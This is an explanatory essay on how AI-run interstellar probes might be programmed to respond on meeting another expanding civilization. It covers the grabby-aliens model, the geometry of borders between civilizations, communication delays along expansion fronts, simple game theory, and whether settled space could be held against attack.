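# Default policies for meeting another expanding civilization or its AI

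## What the policy is for and why it is fixed before launch

A default policy for contact is the rule an interstellar probe follows when it meets another expanding civilization and has received no new instruction from home. Suppose a probe run by an AI is slowing down near a star it has orders to settle, carrying the tools to mine the system and build more probes. Some light-days out, its instruments detect machines already taking apart an asteroid belt, and their design matches nothing the probe's builders ever made. The machines belong to another civilization, or to an AI it built, and have probably come to settle too. The probe could stop where it is, land anyway, turn back, attack, keep quiet or send a greeting. Its response will follow instructions its builders wrote long before, when they didn't know that anyone else would want this star.

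The home civilization is the one that launched the probe and wrote its policy. A rival is another expanding civilization, or an AI that expands on its behalf or in its place. Rivals claim the same stars but are not necessarily hostile. A probe is an uncrewed craft, run by an AI, that settles new star systems and can build more probes. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) describes a recursive process in which each probe travels to the next system, mines it, and makes more probes. A civilization's front is the outer edge of the volume it has settled, and it moves outward as new probes arrive. A border is the surface where two fronts have met.

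All of this is conditional, because nobody has found another civilization. In a review of proposed signs of alien technology, Vidal and colleagues write that nobody knows when or whether the search will find extraterrestrial life. By their figures, a civilization that travelled at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 inferred from such figures, and from the lack of any visitor, that humanity is alone. Vidal and colleagues reject the inference because people have barely begun to look. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) instead concludes from the same premise that if several civilizations exist, their probes should already saturate the galaxy.

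The economist Robin Hanson has a model in which rival civilizations exist but we should not expect to see them. He calls a civilization grabby if it expands fast, lasts, and visibly changes the space it holds. In a 2022 essay collected in *Our Future*, he estimates that such civilizations arise about once per million galaxies, spread at roughly half the speed of light, and would meet our descendants in about a billion years if our descendants also become grabby. The Foresight Institute's *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens*, the write-up of a talk by Hanson, lists the few data behind the estimate: the date at which humans appeared, the absence of visible aliens, and the history of life on one planet. A civilization that doubts the estimate still has to choose a policy. Hanson also points out that young civilizations must decide how much to fear their neighbours long before they know anything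 about them, and that fear alone could lead them to spend enormous resources on arms.

### Why the answer cannot wait for the encounter

An instruction to ask home first is itself a policy, and in practice it means standing still until the reply arrives. If a probe meets a rival's machines at a star 10,000 light years from home, its question takes 10,000 years to arrive and the reply takes as long to come back, so the probe would wait 20,000 years for a ruling. The rival's machines need not wait. Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar flight, describes an early design by Robert Freitas for a self-replicating craft that would produce a copy of itself every 500 years. Even at that slow pace, one factory would finish forty copies before the answer came.

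The home civilization can send corrections by radio after launch, and these travel faster than any front, but they can take a long time to catch up. If the front moves at half the speed of light, a correction sent 1,000 years after launch reaches the leading probes 2,000 years after launch. If the front moves at nine tenths of the speed of light, the correction reaches them 10,000 years after launch. A correction can also reflect only what the home civilization knew when it was sent, so it cannot account for an encounter that happens later. The default policy covers situations that the latest instructions to reach a probe do not address.

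Olson's "Capturing the cosmos", as quoted in Mind Matters' *Will the Driving Force for Space Exploration Be a Religious Cult?* (2024), concludes that a civilization aiming to take the whole accessible universe would have to be nearly certain of its philosophy before launching anything, since "it's no good changing your mind after the launch". This overstates the case a little, because corrections can be sent after launch. But it holds for the first encounters along the front, which may determine where the border runs.

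Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering a different risk, that a civilization's own colonies might seize each other's stars or do something worse. It proposes sending a superintelligent AI with every probe to enforce a short universal code. News of a crime could take millions of years to reach the neighbouring galaxies, so distant punishment would come too late and the rule has to travel with the craft. This reasoning also applies to contact with a rival, as do the drawbacks that Forethought admits. A code that is too hard to update could lock in a mistake, and one that is too easy to update invites tampering. Tampering is a bigger problem with a rival present, because the rival has a strong motive to forge messages from home. Identical copies would also share any flaw, so a rival who found a way to exploit one probe could exploit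 them all.

The home civilization could put a very capable AI on board and let it judge, but it would still have to settle before launch how much the AI may decide and what it may promise. Leaving the matter to the probe's judgement is therefore also a default policy, with a wide mandate (the limits within which a probe may speak, agree or use force for the home civilization). The argument for this policy is good, because a probe could respond far faster than the home civilization. Andreas Hein and Stephen Baxter, in a paper on AI probes summarised by Centauri Dreams, describe an "Ambassador" type that could hold a rapid dialogue on the spot, whereas an exchange of signals between stars might take millennia.

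### A rival that is also expanding

If a probe found a planet of microbes, or a people who had never left their planet, the question would be how far the stronger side should hold back, because the weaker side's choices would hardly alter the outcome. Hanson observes in *Our Future* that when a grabby civilization meets a quiet one, their abilities are so unequal that there is little occasion for war.

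Hanson guesses that two expanding civilizations, by contrast, would meet as rough equals, because after a few million years each would be near the limit of possible technology. One might still have more material close to the point of contact. A commenter on the essay at Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, thought he was probably wrong that their technology would converge. If the commenter is right, some meetings would be lopsided, and the home civilization could not know beforehand whether it would be the stronger or weaker side.

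A peer can fight back. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with Aliens?*, uses the Cold War as a model, in which each side could destroy the other and even had a rationale for striking first, and he advises caution in designing interstellar missions. A peer can also bargain, because it has things to offer and to withhold. Finally, a peer has its own policy. Its machines are as far from home as the probe is, so they too are presumably running on old instructions, and what happens at the star depends on how the two policies interact when each was written without knowledge of the other.

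The rival may not be a single party. Hanson's model, according to the Foresight Institute, assumes nothing about a civilization's coherence or government, only that it keeps others out of its volume. A civilization's machines in the asteroid belt may be unable to speak for its machines at the next star. Rivals may instead already share rules with one another. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) suggests that there may be norms based on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host", and that humanity may have moral and prudential reason to build superintelligence that conforms to them. If so, some default policies would offend other parties as well as the rival we meet.

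### The candidate defaults

Six rules cover most of what a probe might do on contact.

- Halt at contact. The probe takes no further system that the rival has reached, and stops advancing in that direction.
- Hold and defend. It keeps what it settled before contact and uses force against any attempt to take it, but does not attack first.
- Withdraw. It gives up the contested system and falls back, leaving either a gap or a gift.
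- Seize. It tries to take the rival's holdings by force or threat.
- Hide. It sends no signal and keeps its activity as faint as it can. This suits a lone scout better than a civilization that is dismantling asteroids.
- Talk. It opens communication and looks for terms, within whatever mandate it has.

A probe can halt, defend what it has and talk at once, and a policy that prescribes only talk still needs a rule for when nobody answers. Each response also works well against some kind of rival. Seizing works well if the rival always runs, and withdrawing is prudent if the rival always fights and wins. So the home civilization cannot choose among these responses by imagining a single encounter.

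### Judging a policy over every encounter

A policy is a function that takes the record of what the probe has observed and returns an action. A reader's comment on Centauri Dreams sketches a simple one: an exploring probe becomes an Ambassador if it detects intelligent aliens, a Gardener if it finds multicellular life, and a Founder if it finds a pleasant and empty location. The sketch does not cover what the Ambassador does if the aliens keep landing machines and do not reply. A complete policy has an entry for every record that could arise, including ambiguous ones. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam 2026), a mathematical treatment of whether to strike a newly located neighbour, defines an agent's conduct this way, with an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every possible record.

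The most important property of such a function is that it gives one response to each record, even though many different rivals can produce the same record. A rival that will fight to the end and one that will flee may look identical from a few light-days away, and if they do, the probe will treat them the same way. Changing the response to exploit the rival that would flee also changes how the probe treats the one that would fight.

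Let π be the home civilization's policy, ρ the rival's, and U(π, ρ) how good the outcome is on average for the home civilization when the two meet. The home civilization does not know ρ, so it has to weight each possible ρ by its probability P(ρ) and compare policies by the sum V(π) = Σ P(ρ) · U(π, ρ). One term in that sum, P(π) · U(π, π), covers a meeting with a rival that runs the same policy.

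Game theory supplies the vocabulary for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the field as the study of how interactions among rational players produce outcomes with respect to the players' preferences, outcomes that none of them may have intended. The players here are the home civilization and the rival, and a payoff is a number that ranks how good an outcome is for one of them. Suppose that a disputed system is worth 10 to either side, and that a fight costs each side 20 and gives each an even chance of winning. With only two policies on offer, the home civilization's payoffs are these:

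| | Rival seizes | Rival withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Home seizes | −15 | 10 |
| Home withdraws | 0 | 0 |

If a fraction q of rivals seize, seizing yields 10 − 25q on average, which beats withdrawing as long as q is below 0.4. This closely resembles the Hawk-Dove game in evolutionary biology. An equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither side could do better by changing only its own. This game has two equilibria in which each side's move is definite. In one, home seizes and the rival withdraws, and in the other, the roles are reversed. Neither is much use to a civilization writing its policy a million years in advance, because it can't tell which role it will have. If both civilizations reason that the other will probably withdraw, both seize, and each ends up with −15.

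U(π, π) seems to deserve some weight, even though nothing the home civilization writes can alter a distant rival's policy. The two civilizations face nearly the same problem with nearly the same physics, so an argument that persuades one has some chance of persuading the other. A civilization that finds the case for seizing compelling therefore has evidence about q. The strength of this evidence depends on how alike expanding civilizations are, and Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* concedes that it is hard to guess how they will differ. At the least, a policy that does badly against its own copy seems to need some positive reason to think rivals will be unlike the civilization that wrote it. Halting passes this check easily, since two civilizations that both halt each keep what they have.

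The last term is commitment, which means binding one's own future action so that it cannot be undone. A probe that will fight for a system whatever the losses, and cannot be persuaded otherwise, may never have to fight if the rival knows this. But before launch there is nobody to tell, and the rival may have bound its own probes just as early and just as blindly. A commitment race can leave both sides stuck with incompatible demands in this way. Another reader at Overcoming Bias remarks that every contact along a border between two very large volumes is a first contact, so a reputation earned at one star does not spread easily.

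The table above also assumes that there are two players. Dam considers an agent that wants only to survive, has located a neighbour and cannot be sure that nobody else is watching. In one of his examples the neighbour is a known aggressor, and striking it gives the agent 2.63 expected periods of survival out of three, against 1.91 for doing nothing. Striking is sure to remain the better choice only if the agent gives a probability of at most about 0.445 to some unseen party acting, whether by attacking, by helping or by striking the aggressor itself. Above that threshold, some belief about the unseen parties makes striking the worse choice, and over two hundred later periods the threshold falls to 0.039. A rule that considers only the rival in front of the probe therefore implicitly assumes that nobody else will interfere. The result doesn't show that striking is wrong, and Dam says that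 it recommends no course.

The bet is better when third parties are far away, because their replies come late. Over six later periods, the threshold in the same example rises from 0.398 to 0.768 as the earliest possible reply moves from the first period to the fifth. If expanding civilizations are as rare as Hanson thinks, a third one would usually be very distant compared with machines orbiting the same star. He allows, though, that quiet civilizations may be far more numerous.

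## Where two expansion fronts meet

Hanson's estimate that our descendants would meet a rival in about a billion years comes from a model he built with three colleagues. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) treats the settling of the universe as a random process and fits it to a few facts about the Earth and the sky. The results suggest how many rivals a civilization should expect, how far apart they would be, and how soon two fronts would meet.

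### The grabby-aliens model

The model has three assumptions beyond the definition of a grabby civilization. These civilizations all expand at the same speed. They arise at random, with the same chance everywhere except inside a volume that another grabby civilization already holds, where none can arise. None dies out unless another displaces it.

In a small region that no front has reached, the chance that a grabby civilization has arisen by time t after the Big Bang is (t/k)ⁿ. The power n sets how steeply the chance rises, and the constant k sets the timescale. The only other parameter is the expansion speed s.

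The power n comes from a theory of evolution in which life must pass n steps in order before it can settle space, and each step takes far longer on average than the T years for which a planet stays habitable. Almost every planet fails, and the chance of finishing in time is proportional to Tⁿ, so with six hard steps a planet with twice the time is 64 times as likely to succeed. On the rare planets that succeed, each step takes T/(n+1) on average, however hard it was, and the time left over at the end averages the same. On Earth, life first appeared about 0.4 billion years after the planet became habitable, and complex life can survive for about another 1.1 billion years. With a window of 5.4 billion years, the first interval implies about 12 hard steps and the second about 4. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as their middle value for n and 3 to 12 as plausible.

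They estimate the timescale k from today's date. They assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within ten million years or so, and that nothing is special about our place and time. The present, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, is then roughly a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations arise. This works even if our descendants never expand. They compare it to someone on a strange planet who learns something about its gravity by judging that she could jump 1.3 metres, without actually jumping.

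Hanson and colleagues infer the expansion speed s from the fact that we see no grabby civilizations in the sky. When a new grabby civilization arises, others already hold a third to a half of space on average. If their fronts moved slowly, the huge volumes they had altered would be visible, and most would look wider than the full moon. A fast front arrives soon after its own light, so any place from which someone could see it has probably been overrun already. Observers who see no altered volumes therefore probably live in a universe with fast fronts. Speeds below about a third of light speed fit our empty sky badly, and they conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half of light speed.

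The argument that grabby civilizations exist starts from a puzzle about when humanity appeared. Most stars will far outlive the sun. If their planets can host advanced life, the steep power law puts nearly all such life in the distant future, and humanity looks oddly early. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, no new civilizations can arise after that, and humanity's date is typical.

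With these inputs, grabby civilizations hold 40 to 50% of the universe today, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Most of these galaxies are small, and the Milky Way has as many stars as a thousand average ones. At the density of galaxies that Hanson and colleagues use, neighbouring civilizations would arise roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light years apart. Vidal and colleagues, reporting separate work by the physicist S. Jay Olson, also give distances on the order of a billion light years. If n is 6 and fronts move at half the speed of light, the middle half of civilizations first meet another between 490 million and 2.2 billion years after they begin to expand, and one in a hundred does so within 19 million years.

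The model does not cover what happens after two civilizations meet. Hanson and colleagues say that grabby civilizations might fight over volumes or keep peaceful borders, and they make no assumption about which. The dates of contact do not depend on which happens, because they follow from where and when each civilization started. The galaxy counts do, because they are based on each side stopping where it meets the other and keeping what it has. A civilization able to take settled galaxies by force would change them. At the Foresight Institute talk, an audience member objected that expanding populations in nature do not stop at a wall, and that predators and prey would mix across it. Hanson answered that he was abstracting from such detail at a scale of millions of galaxies. That is good enough for estimating when fronts meet, but a default policy has to settle what happens after they do.

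### Doubts about the numbers

The hard steps are the most disputed input. A reader of Overcoming Bias commented that nobody has defined their number well, and that one could argue for dozens, one, or none. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, writes that Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged the idea of hard steps in 2025, and he offers a model without them. In his model, each galaxy has a constant chance per billion years of launching a self-spreading wave, but no wave can start before a chosen date. Each wave moves outward at a fixed speed and converts every galaxy it reaches. The share of galaxies converted by now is 1 − e^(−X), where X is the expected number of launches whose waves could have reached a typical galaxy by now.

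Launches can be extremely rare and still fill the universe. If waves travel at a tenth of light speed and could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe is full today if one galaxy in a million has ever launched one. For waves close to light speed, one in a billion is enough, because the volume a wave fills grows with the cube of its speed. A launch rate ten times higher takes the universe from half full to 99.9% full. If launches happen at all, fronts are therefore likely to meet, whatever the number of hard steps. But we can't tell from Kipping's calculation whether any launches have happened.

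The chance of meeting another expanding civilization depends partly on how we should reason from our own existence, and experts disagree about that. The self-indication assumption favours hypotheses that imply more observers like us, while the self-sampling assumption favours those that make us more typical of the observers who exist. In 2022 Tristan Cook replicated and extended the grabby-aliens model with wide uncertainty on every parameter. Using self-indication, he found it almost certain that many grabby civilizations will arise in the region our descendants could affect. Using self-sampling, as Hanson and colleagues had implicitly done, he was about 85% confident that none will. This second result depends heavily on whether planets of long-lived stars can host advanced life. If they certainly can, self-sampling favours rivals too. Kipping gets a milder result from a rough calculation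 using self-indication, which most favours a universe that is about 63% full. An emptier universe produces few observers, and a fuller one leaves them little room. Cook's estimates of the chance of rivals range from about 15% to near certainty, and even 15% justifies writing a policy for meeting them.

Expansion might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev 2026) argues that a civilization expanding through AI-run machines would do it quietly, with light probes, slow and controlled replication, and little wasted energy. Ivliev estimates that a 10-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed carries only about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. His argument is a hypothesis backed by rough estimates. One reason to doubt it, from Hanson and colleagues, is that expanding species and cultures on Earth have tended to use new territory heavily and so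 change it. But they grant that if the changes are subtle, we can't infer from the empty sky how fast rivals expand. In their model, halving the speed also halves the distance between neighbours. If Ivliev is right, the nearest rival could be closer than the headline numbers imply, and a probe might get no warning of it.

### The shape of the border

Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out where the border runs between two civilizations that expand toward each other and each keep whatever they reach first. He uses comoving distance, which factors out the expansion of the universe so that galaxies stay in place on the map. A front that always moves at speed v past the local galaxies slows down on this map as space stretches. Light slows by the same factor, so the geometry stays simple in conformal time, which is time measured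 by a clock that slows with them. The worked figures below use conformal time, which would differ from ordinary time by less than a tenth over the next two billion years.

If two civilizations start expanding at the same time from home galaxies a distance D apart, and both fronts move at speed v, the fronts meet halfway and the border is a flat plane. If one starts h years earlier, its front has travelled vh farther than the other when they meet. The two distances add up to D, so the older front has covered (D + vh)/2 and the younger one (D − vh)/2. The border is therefore vh/2 from the midpoint, toward the younger civilization's home. With a head start of 100 million years, fronts moving at half the speed of light, and homes a billion light years apart, the border shifts by 25 million light years, so the older civilization gets 525 million light years of the line between them and the younger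 gets 475 million.

Away from that line too, every point on the border is farther from the older home than from the younger one by exactly vh. Points with a constant difference of distances from two fixed points form a hyperboloid, a curved sheet that here bends around the younger civilization. Olson places the homes at −C and +C on the x axis and writes the sheet as x²/A² − (y² + z²)/B² = 1, where A is half the radius the older civilization had reached when the younger one set out, and B² = C² − A². In the example, a head start of 100 million years gains the older civilization little because its neighbour is a billion light years away. Even far out, the border leans less than three degrees from a flat plane.

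The head start is much larger if the younger civilization can already see the older one when it starts expanding. Light has then had time to cross the distance D between them, so the older civilization has been expanding for at least D/c years. The younger one's share of the line falls to at most (1 − v/c)/2, which is a quarter at half the speed of light and a twentieth at nine tenths. So beyond a certain point, a higher speed limit on travel stops helping the younger civilization. In Olson's formula, with homes a billion light years apart, its final volume is about 690 cubic billion light years if both sides expand at half of light speed, 1,140 at three quarters, and only 780 at nine tenths. Distance gives little protection. The younger civilization's final volume changes by a factor of only about two between a nearby rival and one eight billion light years away.

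Two visible rivals can be enough to enclose a civilization. Olson calls a civilization trapped if its expansion ends at a border in every direction before the accelerating expansion of the universe would have stopped it. If both rivals appear three billion light years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, this happens at expansion speeds above 0.76 of light speed. If they are on opposite sides of the sky, his formula gives a threshold of about 0.29. Both calculations favour the civilization, because they assume that it sees the rivals at the very start of their expansion and that there are no others it cannot yet see. In the simulations by Hanson and colleagues, grabby civilizations eventually fill all of space, so each has neighbours on every side. A civilization in that position would have to apply its border policy in every direction it expands.

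Olson assumes that the first side to reach a point owns it, which rewards speed, and that the two sides neither share nor fight. He defends the thin border by noting that self-reproducing craft could fill a galaxy faster than they could cross the gap to the next one, so the two sides would rarely share a galaxy. If so, their machines would seldom meet in the same asteroid belt, and most probes would discover a rival by seeing that it already holds a neighbouring galaxy. To test whether the front would be smooth, he simulated craft hopping between 44,215 galaxies in jumps of at most 60 million light years. The shortest routes averaged 1.1% longer than a straight line, with a standard deviation of 0.85%. That suggests the front would be uneven by a few million light years after travelling 500 million. This is small compared with the 25 million in the example, but large enough to decide who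 reaches a given galaxy first.

### Why the contacts happen in ignorance of one another

Two spheres that grow toward each other touch first at a single point. As they keep growing, the place where they meet becomes a circle that widens across the border. Take the simple case again, with both fronts starting together a distance D apart. They touch after D/2v years. At a later time t each sphere has radius vt, and by Pythagoras the circle of contact has radius

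ρ = √(v²t² − D²/4).

When the fronts first touch, this circle is growing infinitely fast, and for some time it grows faster than light. This breaks no law of physics because nothing travels along the circle. Different probes reach different parts of the border at nearly the same time, each along its own path from home.

News of the first touch does travel along the border, and at best it moves at c. It catches the circle when c(t − D/2v) equals ρ. Squaring both sides and cancelling the common factor leaves a delay, counted from the first touch, of

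Dv/(c² − v²).

Consider two civilizations a billion light years apart that begin expanding at the same time, each at half the speed of light. For about 670 million years after their fronts first meet, every new contact between them happens before news of the first can arrive.

Probes farther out could still receive warnings from contacts closer to them than the first one. The circle slows as it widens, and once it moves more slowly than light, a message from one contact can reach a neighbouring part of the border before the fronts meet there. In the example this happens about 155 million years after the first touch, when the circle has a radius of 289 million light years. Inside that radius, no probe can receive word of another contact before its own. Outside it, early warning is possible but may be short. A probe that meets the rival 500 million light years from the midpoint could hear of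 another contact at most 48 million years before its own.

The size of this zone depends strongly on speed. For homes a billion light years apart:

| Speed of both fronts | Radius within which no contact can have news of another | Delay before news of the first touch catches the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 50 million light years | 100 million years |
| 0.5c | 289 million light years | 670 million years |
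| 0.9c | 1.03 billion light years | 4.7 billion years |

If only two civilizations existed, their border could grow far wider than this, and news would eventually arrive before most contacts. But other civilizations usually cut a border short. Suppose civilizations are spaced on a cubic grid, each a billion light years from its nearest neighbours, and all start expanding at half of light speed on the same date. Each border is then a square a billion light years across. In about a quarter of that square, no news of an earlier contact can arrive before the fronts meet. The fronts reach over 99% of the square before word of the first touch arrives. A reader of Hanson's blog remarked that every contact along such a border is a first contact. This is strictly true near the middle. Farther out it is true in a weaker sense, because the probes may know that others have met the rival, but not how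 the longest-running encounter has turned out.

Hanson and colleagues point out that, if fronts move slower than light, a civilization sees the first loud rival it will meet before they meet. In the example, light from the rival's first altered galaxies reaches the leading probes about 330 million years before first contact. The probes have time to study the rival, and those close enough together can share what they find. But none of them can learn how the rival's probes behave on contact before contact happens.

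### One policy, carried out thousands of times

The home civilization cannot coordinate the probes either, since a question sent at first contact would not be answered for a billion years. More distant colonies could never get an answer, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, shows that if a civilization expands at speed v with no rivals in the way, home and a new colony can exchange at least n successive signals in only 1/(1 + nv/c)³ of its final volume. At half the speed of light, new colonies in about 70% of that volume can never get even one signal home, and only those in an eighth of it can send a question and receive a reply.

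The same default policy runs in many places at once. At the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues use, the zone of complete ignorance in the example contains about 4,000 galaxies, counting a layer one galaxy deep along the border. Each galaxy has a separate encounter with the rival, and the others cannot learn from it in time. If the policy causes a common signal from the rival to be misread, the same mistake will occur in thousands of places before a correction could reach any of them.

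Even a policy that rarely attacks is likely to start a fight somewhere along a large front. Suppose that a probe seizes the rival's holdings in one contact out of a thousand, either because its instructions include a small random element or because it sometimes mistakes mining for an attack. Across 4,000 independent encounters, the chance that at least one turns violent is 98%. Errors by the rival's probes raise the risk further. The home civilization should therefore judge a policy by what happens when some encounters go wrong and the rest of the front has not yet heard. A complete policy also specifies how probes respond to late news from elsewhere on the border, including news that the rival or the home civilization's own probes started a fight.

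## Whether settled space can be taken by force

Olson's border and the galaxy counts of the grabby-aliens model both assume that each side keeps whatever it reaches first. That holds only if taking settled space requires more resources than the space is worth. Whether it does depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the amount of resources an attacker must use to overcome a given amount used for defence. On Earth the balance varies with terrain and technology. For example, mountains favour defenders and open country favours attackers, according to Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain*.

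The balance also depends on whether the attacker wants to conquer a system (take it over and use it), destroy it (wipe out the rival's machines there), or deny it (keep the rival from using it, whether or not the attacker ever arrives). A bombardment that melts every factory around a star would destroy and deny the system, but the attacker would still have to travel there to use it.

Suppose a system is worth V to an attacker, a fraction s of that value survives the fighting, the defender has invested D in defence, and the attacker must invest k times as much to overcome it. Conquest is profitable only if sV is greater than kD, so the defender can make it unprofitable by investing sV/k. If half the value survives, the defender must invest 5% of the system's value when attack takes ten times the resources of defence, 50% when they take the same, and five times the system's value when attack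 takes a tenth as much. An attacker who destroys the system or denies it to a rival gains none of this value and so needs some other motive, such as fear of what the rival will do later.

### A war between two galaxies

The fullest attempt to estimate the balance between attack and defence is *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. He imagines that a civilization filling the Andromeda galaxy attacks an equal that fills the Milky Way, 2.5 million light years away. Both have reached the limits of technology and can use most of their galaxy's energy, and nothing travels faster than light. Rob Wiblin's 2026 presentation of the argument for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, adds little independent evidence because it uses the same weapons and defences and most of the same figures.

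Lasers are the fastest weapon. The attacker surrounds its stars with Dyson spheres, swarms of collectors that capture most of a star's output, and uses the power to fire beams at the defender. The space between galaxies is so empty that it absorbs almost none of the light. Millidge supposes that a whole galaxy could deliver 10³⁵ watts to one small target. The defender gets no warning because the beam travels at the speed of light.

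The beam's weakness is that it can't change course and the attacker aims it with old information. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. Stars and planets move predictably enough to be hit anyway, but a habitat that changes course at random does not. If the habitat changed its speed by one kilometre per second just after the attacker's last view of it, it could be about 17 light years from where the attacker expected when the beam arrived. If the attacker widened the beam to cover a disc of that radius, its 10³⁵ watts would come to about 1.3 watts per square metre, a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

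Projectiles avoid this problem because they can steer. The attacker accelerates lumps of matter to perhaps nine tenths of the speed of light, fast enough to do their damage without explosives. Each carries sensors, surveys the target galaxy during the last tens of thousands of years of its flight, and homes in on a single habitat. The attacker can keep the projectiles cold and dark and have each one break into many smaller ones near the end. But they are slower than light, so a defender who watches for them has time to respond. The defender can stop a projectile without destroying it by burning off part of its surface with a laser, which blinds its sensors and pushes it off course, so that it will almost certainly hit nothing.

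Invasion ships are the only one of these weapons that can conquer, but Millidge thinks they are the weakest. They must brake before they arrive. Ships that brake with rockets have to carry the fuel all the way, and their exhaust points at the defender for what may be thousands of years. A magnetic sail, which brakes against the thin gas between the stars, needs no fuel but gives off radiation. The ships then arrive without any industry in a galaxy where the defender claimed the easy-to-reach material long ago. Millidge therefore expects an attacker to invade only after a long bombardment has wrecked the defender's sensors. The attacker would then send small self-replicating probes to settle in the ruins, multiply, and build lasers inside the galaxy, where aiming delays shrink from millions of years to thousands or hundreds.

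Much of Millidge's confidence in the defender depends on preparation. A careful civilization would take the hydrogen out of its stars and share it among billions of habitats that move on irregular paths, each with fuel for billions of years. It would treat anything it built around stars and black holes as expendable, and keep spare factories switched off in obscure orbits. It would need telescopes and outposts far beyond the galaxy's edge, perhaps with dust clouds along the likely approaches to damage projectiles and light them up, and patrols to find any enemy probe that got through. It would also keep second-strike forces, which are weapons able to survive a surprise attack and hit back. Scattering would slow the civilization's thinking, because large minds work best when their parts are close together. But it would have to scatter before it saw a threat, because a laser attack arrives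 without warning.

Millidge concludes that an attacker would use far more resources against such a defender than it could gain. Even an AI that only wanted to make as many paperclips as possible would make more by staying in its own galaxy. He expects each galaxy to belong entirely to whoever settled it first, with short wars where two sides arrived at about the same time.

### Checking the physics

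Two of the published figures are wrong, but the errors don't affect the argument. Millidge and Wiblin both say that a projectile fired at 0.9 of light speed from 2.5 million light years away gives up to 250,000 years of warning. The projectile would take 2.78 million years to arrive and light from its launch would take 2.5 million, so the warning would be about 280,000 years. Millidge also writes that a 10³⁵-watt beam would vaporise the Earth in 10 microseconds, and Wiblin says it would take a few microseconds. The energy needed to pull the Earth apart against its own gravity is 2.2 × 10³² joules, which that beam would deliver in about 2 milliseconds.

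The error about focusing is more serious. A beam spreads as it travels, and the radius of the spot it makes is at least

r = 1.22 λL/D,

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the emitter. For light with a wavelength of one micrometre and a spot 300 kilometres in radius at 2.5 million light years, D is about 10¹¹ metres, or two thirds of the distance from the Earth to the sun. Millidge has emitters thousands of kilometres across, which is too small by a factor of tens of thousands. His own figure for telescopes shows the mismatch. He says an array 100 astronomical units across (one unit is the Earth's distance from the sun) could make out a region one kilometre wide in Andromeda, and the same optics would require about a third of a unit to focus on 300 kilometres.

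An unsigned online review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant*, also identifies beam spreading as Millidge's biggest mistake, but it overcorrects by giving a required width of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, which its own formula does not support.

Even after this correction, a laser could still target anything on a predictable orbit. A solid disc 10¹¹ metres across would have about 3% of the area of a Dyson sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit, so a civilization that builds such spheres has the material. It would have to keep the emitters in step to a fraction of a micrometre across 100 million kilometres, which nobody knows how to do. If it could build nothing wider than 3,000 kilometres, each beam would spread to a radius of about 10 million kilometres, and the Earth would catch less than a millionth of the power. At 10³⁵ watts, the Earth would still absorb enough energy to come apart in about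 an hour and a half.

Some of the review's other objections are weaker than they look. It says that emitters spread across a galaxy could not be synchronised during a battle, but they don't need to be, because each star can aim its own beam and fire on a date fixed long before. The review also estimates that deflecting a million-tonne projectile would take around 10²⁰ joules, which it calls too much for a mere nudge. At 0.9 of light speed, though, that projectile carries about 10²⁶ joules, so the defender would use only about a millionth of the energy the attacker did. The review is right to reject Millidge's suggestion of hiding from lasers behind a black hole, whose gravity bends light around it and concentrates some of that light on the far side. It is also right that scattered habitats give off as much heat as crowded ones, so a rival could tell that the galaxy was inhabited. The rival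 still could not predict where a given habitat would be in several million years.

The unnamed reviewer thinks defence probably does win between galaxies. On the corrected figures, that holds for conquest and for destroying a civilization that has already dispersed, but not for denial, in which an attacker makes a galaxy's best sites unusable without taking the galaxy. Millidge grants that a stubborn attacker could keep bombarding indefinitely, so that nobody could safely build around the defender's remaining stars or its central black hole.

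### The case for striking first

The essayist Gwern Branwen reached the opposite conclusion. In *Colder Wars* he lists four features that made a surprise nuclear attack tempting early in the Cold War: attacks could come from many places at once, each one was devastating, nothing could stop them, and the victim could not see them early enough to respond. He argues that all four apply more strongly in space.

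The weapon Branwen describes is an asteroid or a small moon. An attacker secretly enters the belt of icy bodies at the edge of a planetary system, fits one with motors and sends it inward, perhaps covered in soot so that it reflects no light. Halley's comet has a mass of at least 200 billion tonnes. A defender who shattered such a body more than about two hours before impact would make most of the pieces miss if they flew apart sideways at one kilometre per second, because they would spread wider than the Earth in that time. Branwen argues that breaking it up would achieve little, because a billion tonnes of fragments still carry the momentum of a billion tonnes of ice, but his conclusion holds only if the fragments stay together.

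His best argument is that the victim of an asteroid attack may be unable to identify the attacker. Deterrence works on Earth because investigators can trace a nuclear weapon, by radar or by its fallout, to the country that made it. An asteroid taken from the victim's own system carries no evidence of who sent it. An attacker could also steal one from a third civilization's system, so that the victim retaliates against the wrong party.

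Branwen also notes that a defender can see attackers coming, bury itself under rock, and use oceans to absorb heat. But a guided asteroid has some of the same advantages, and it can lose every exchange of fire and still succeed if it lasts until impact. He admits that it is unclear which side has the overall advantage, and continues on the pessimistic assumption.

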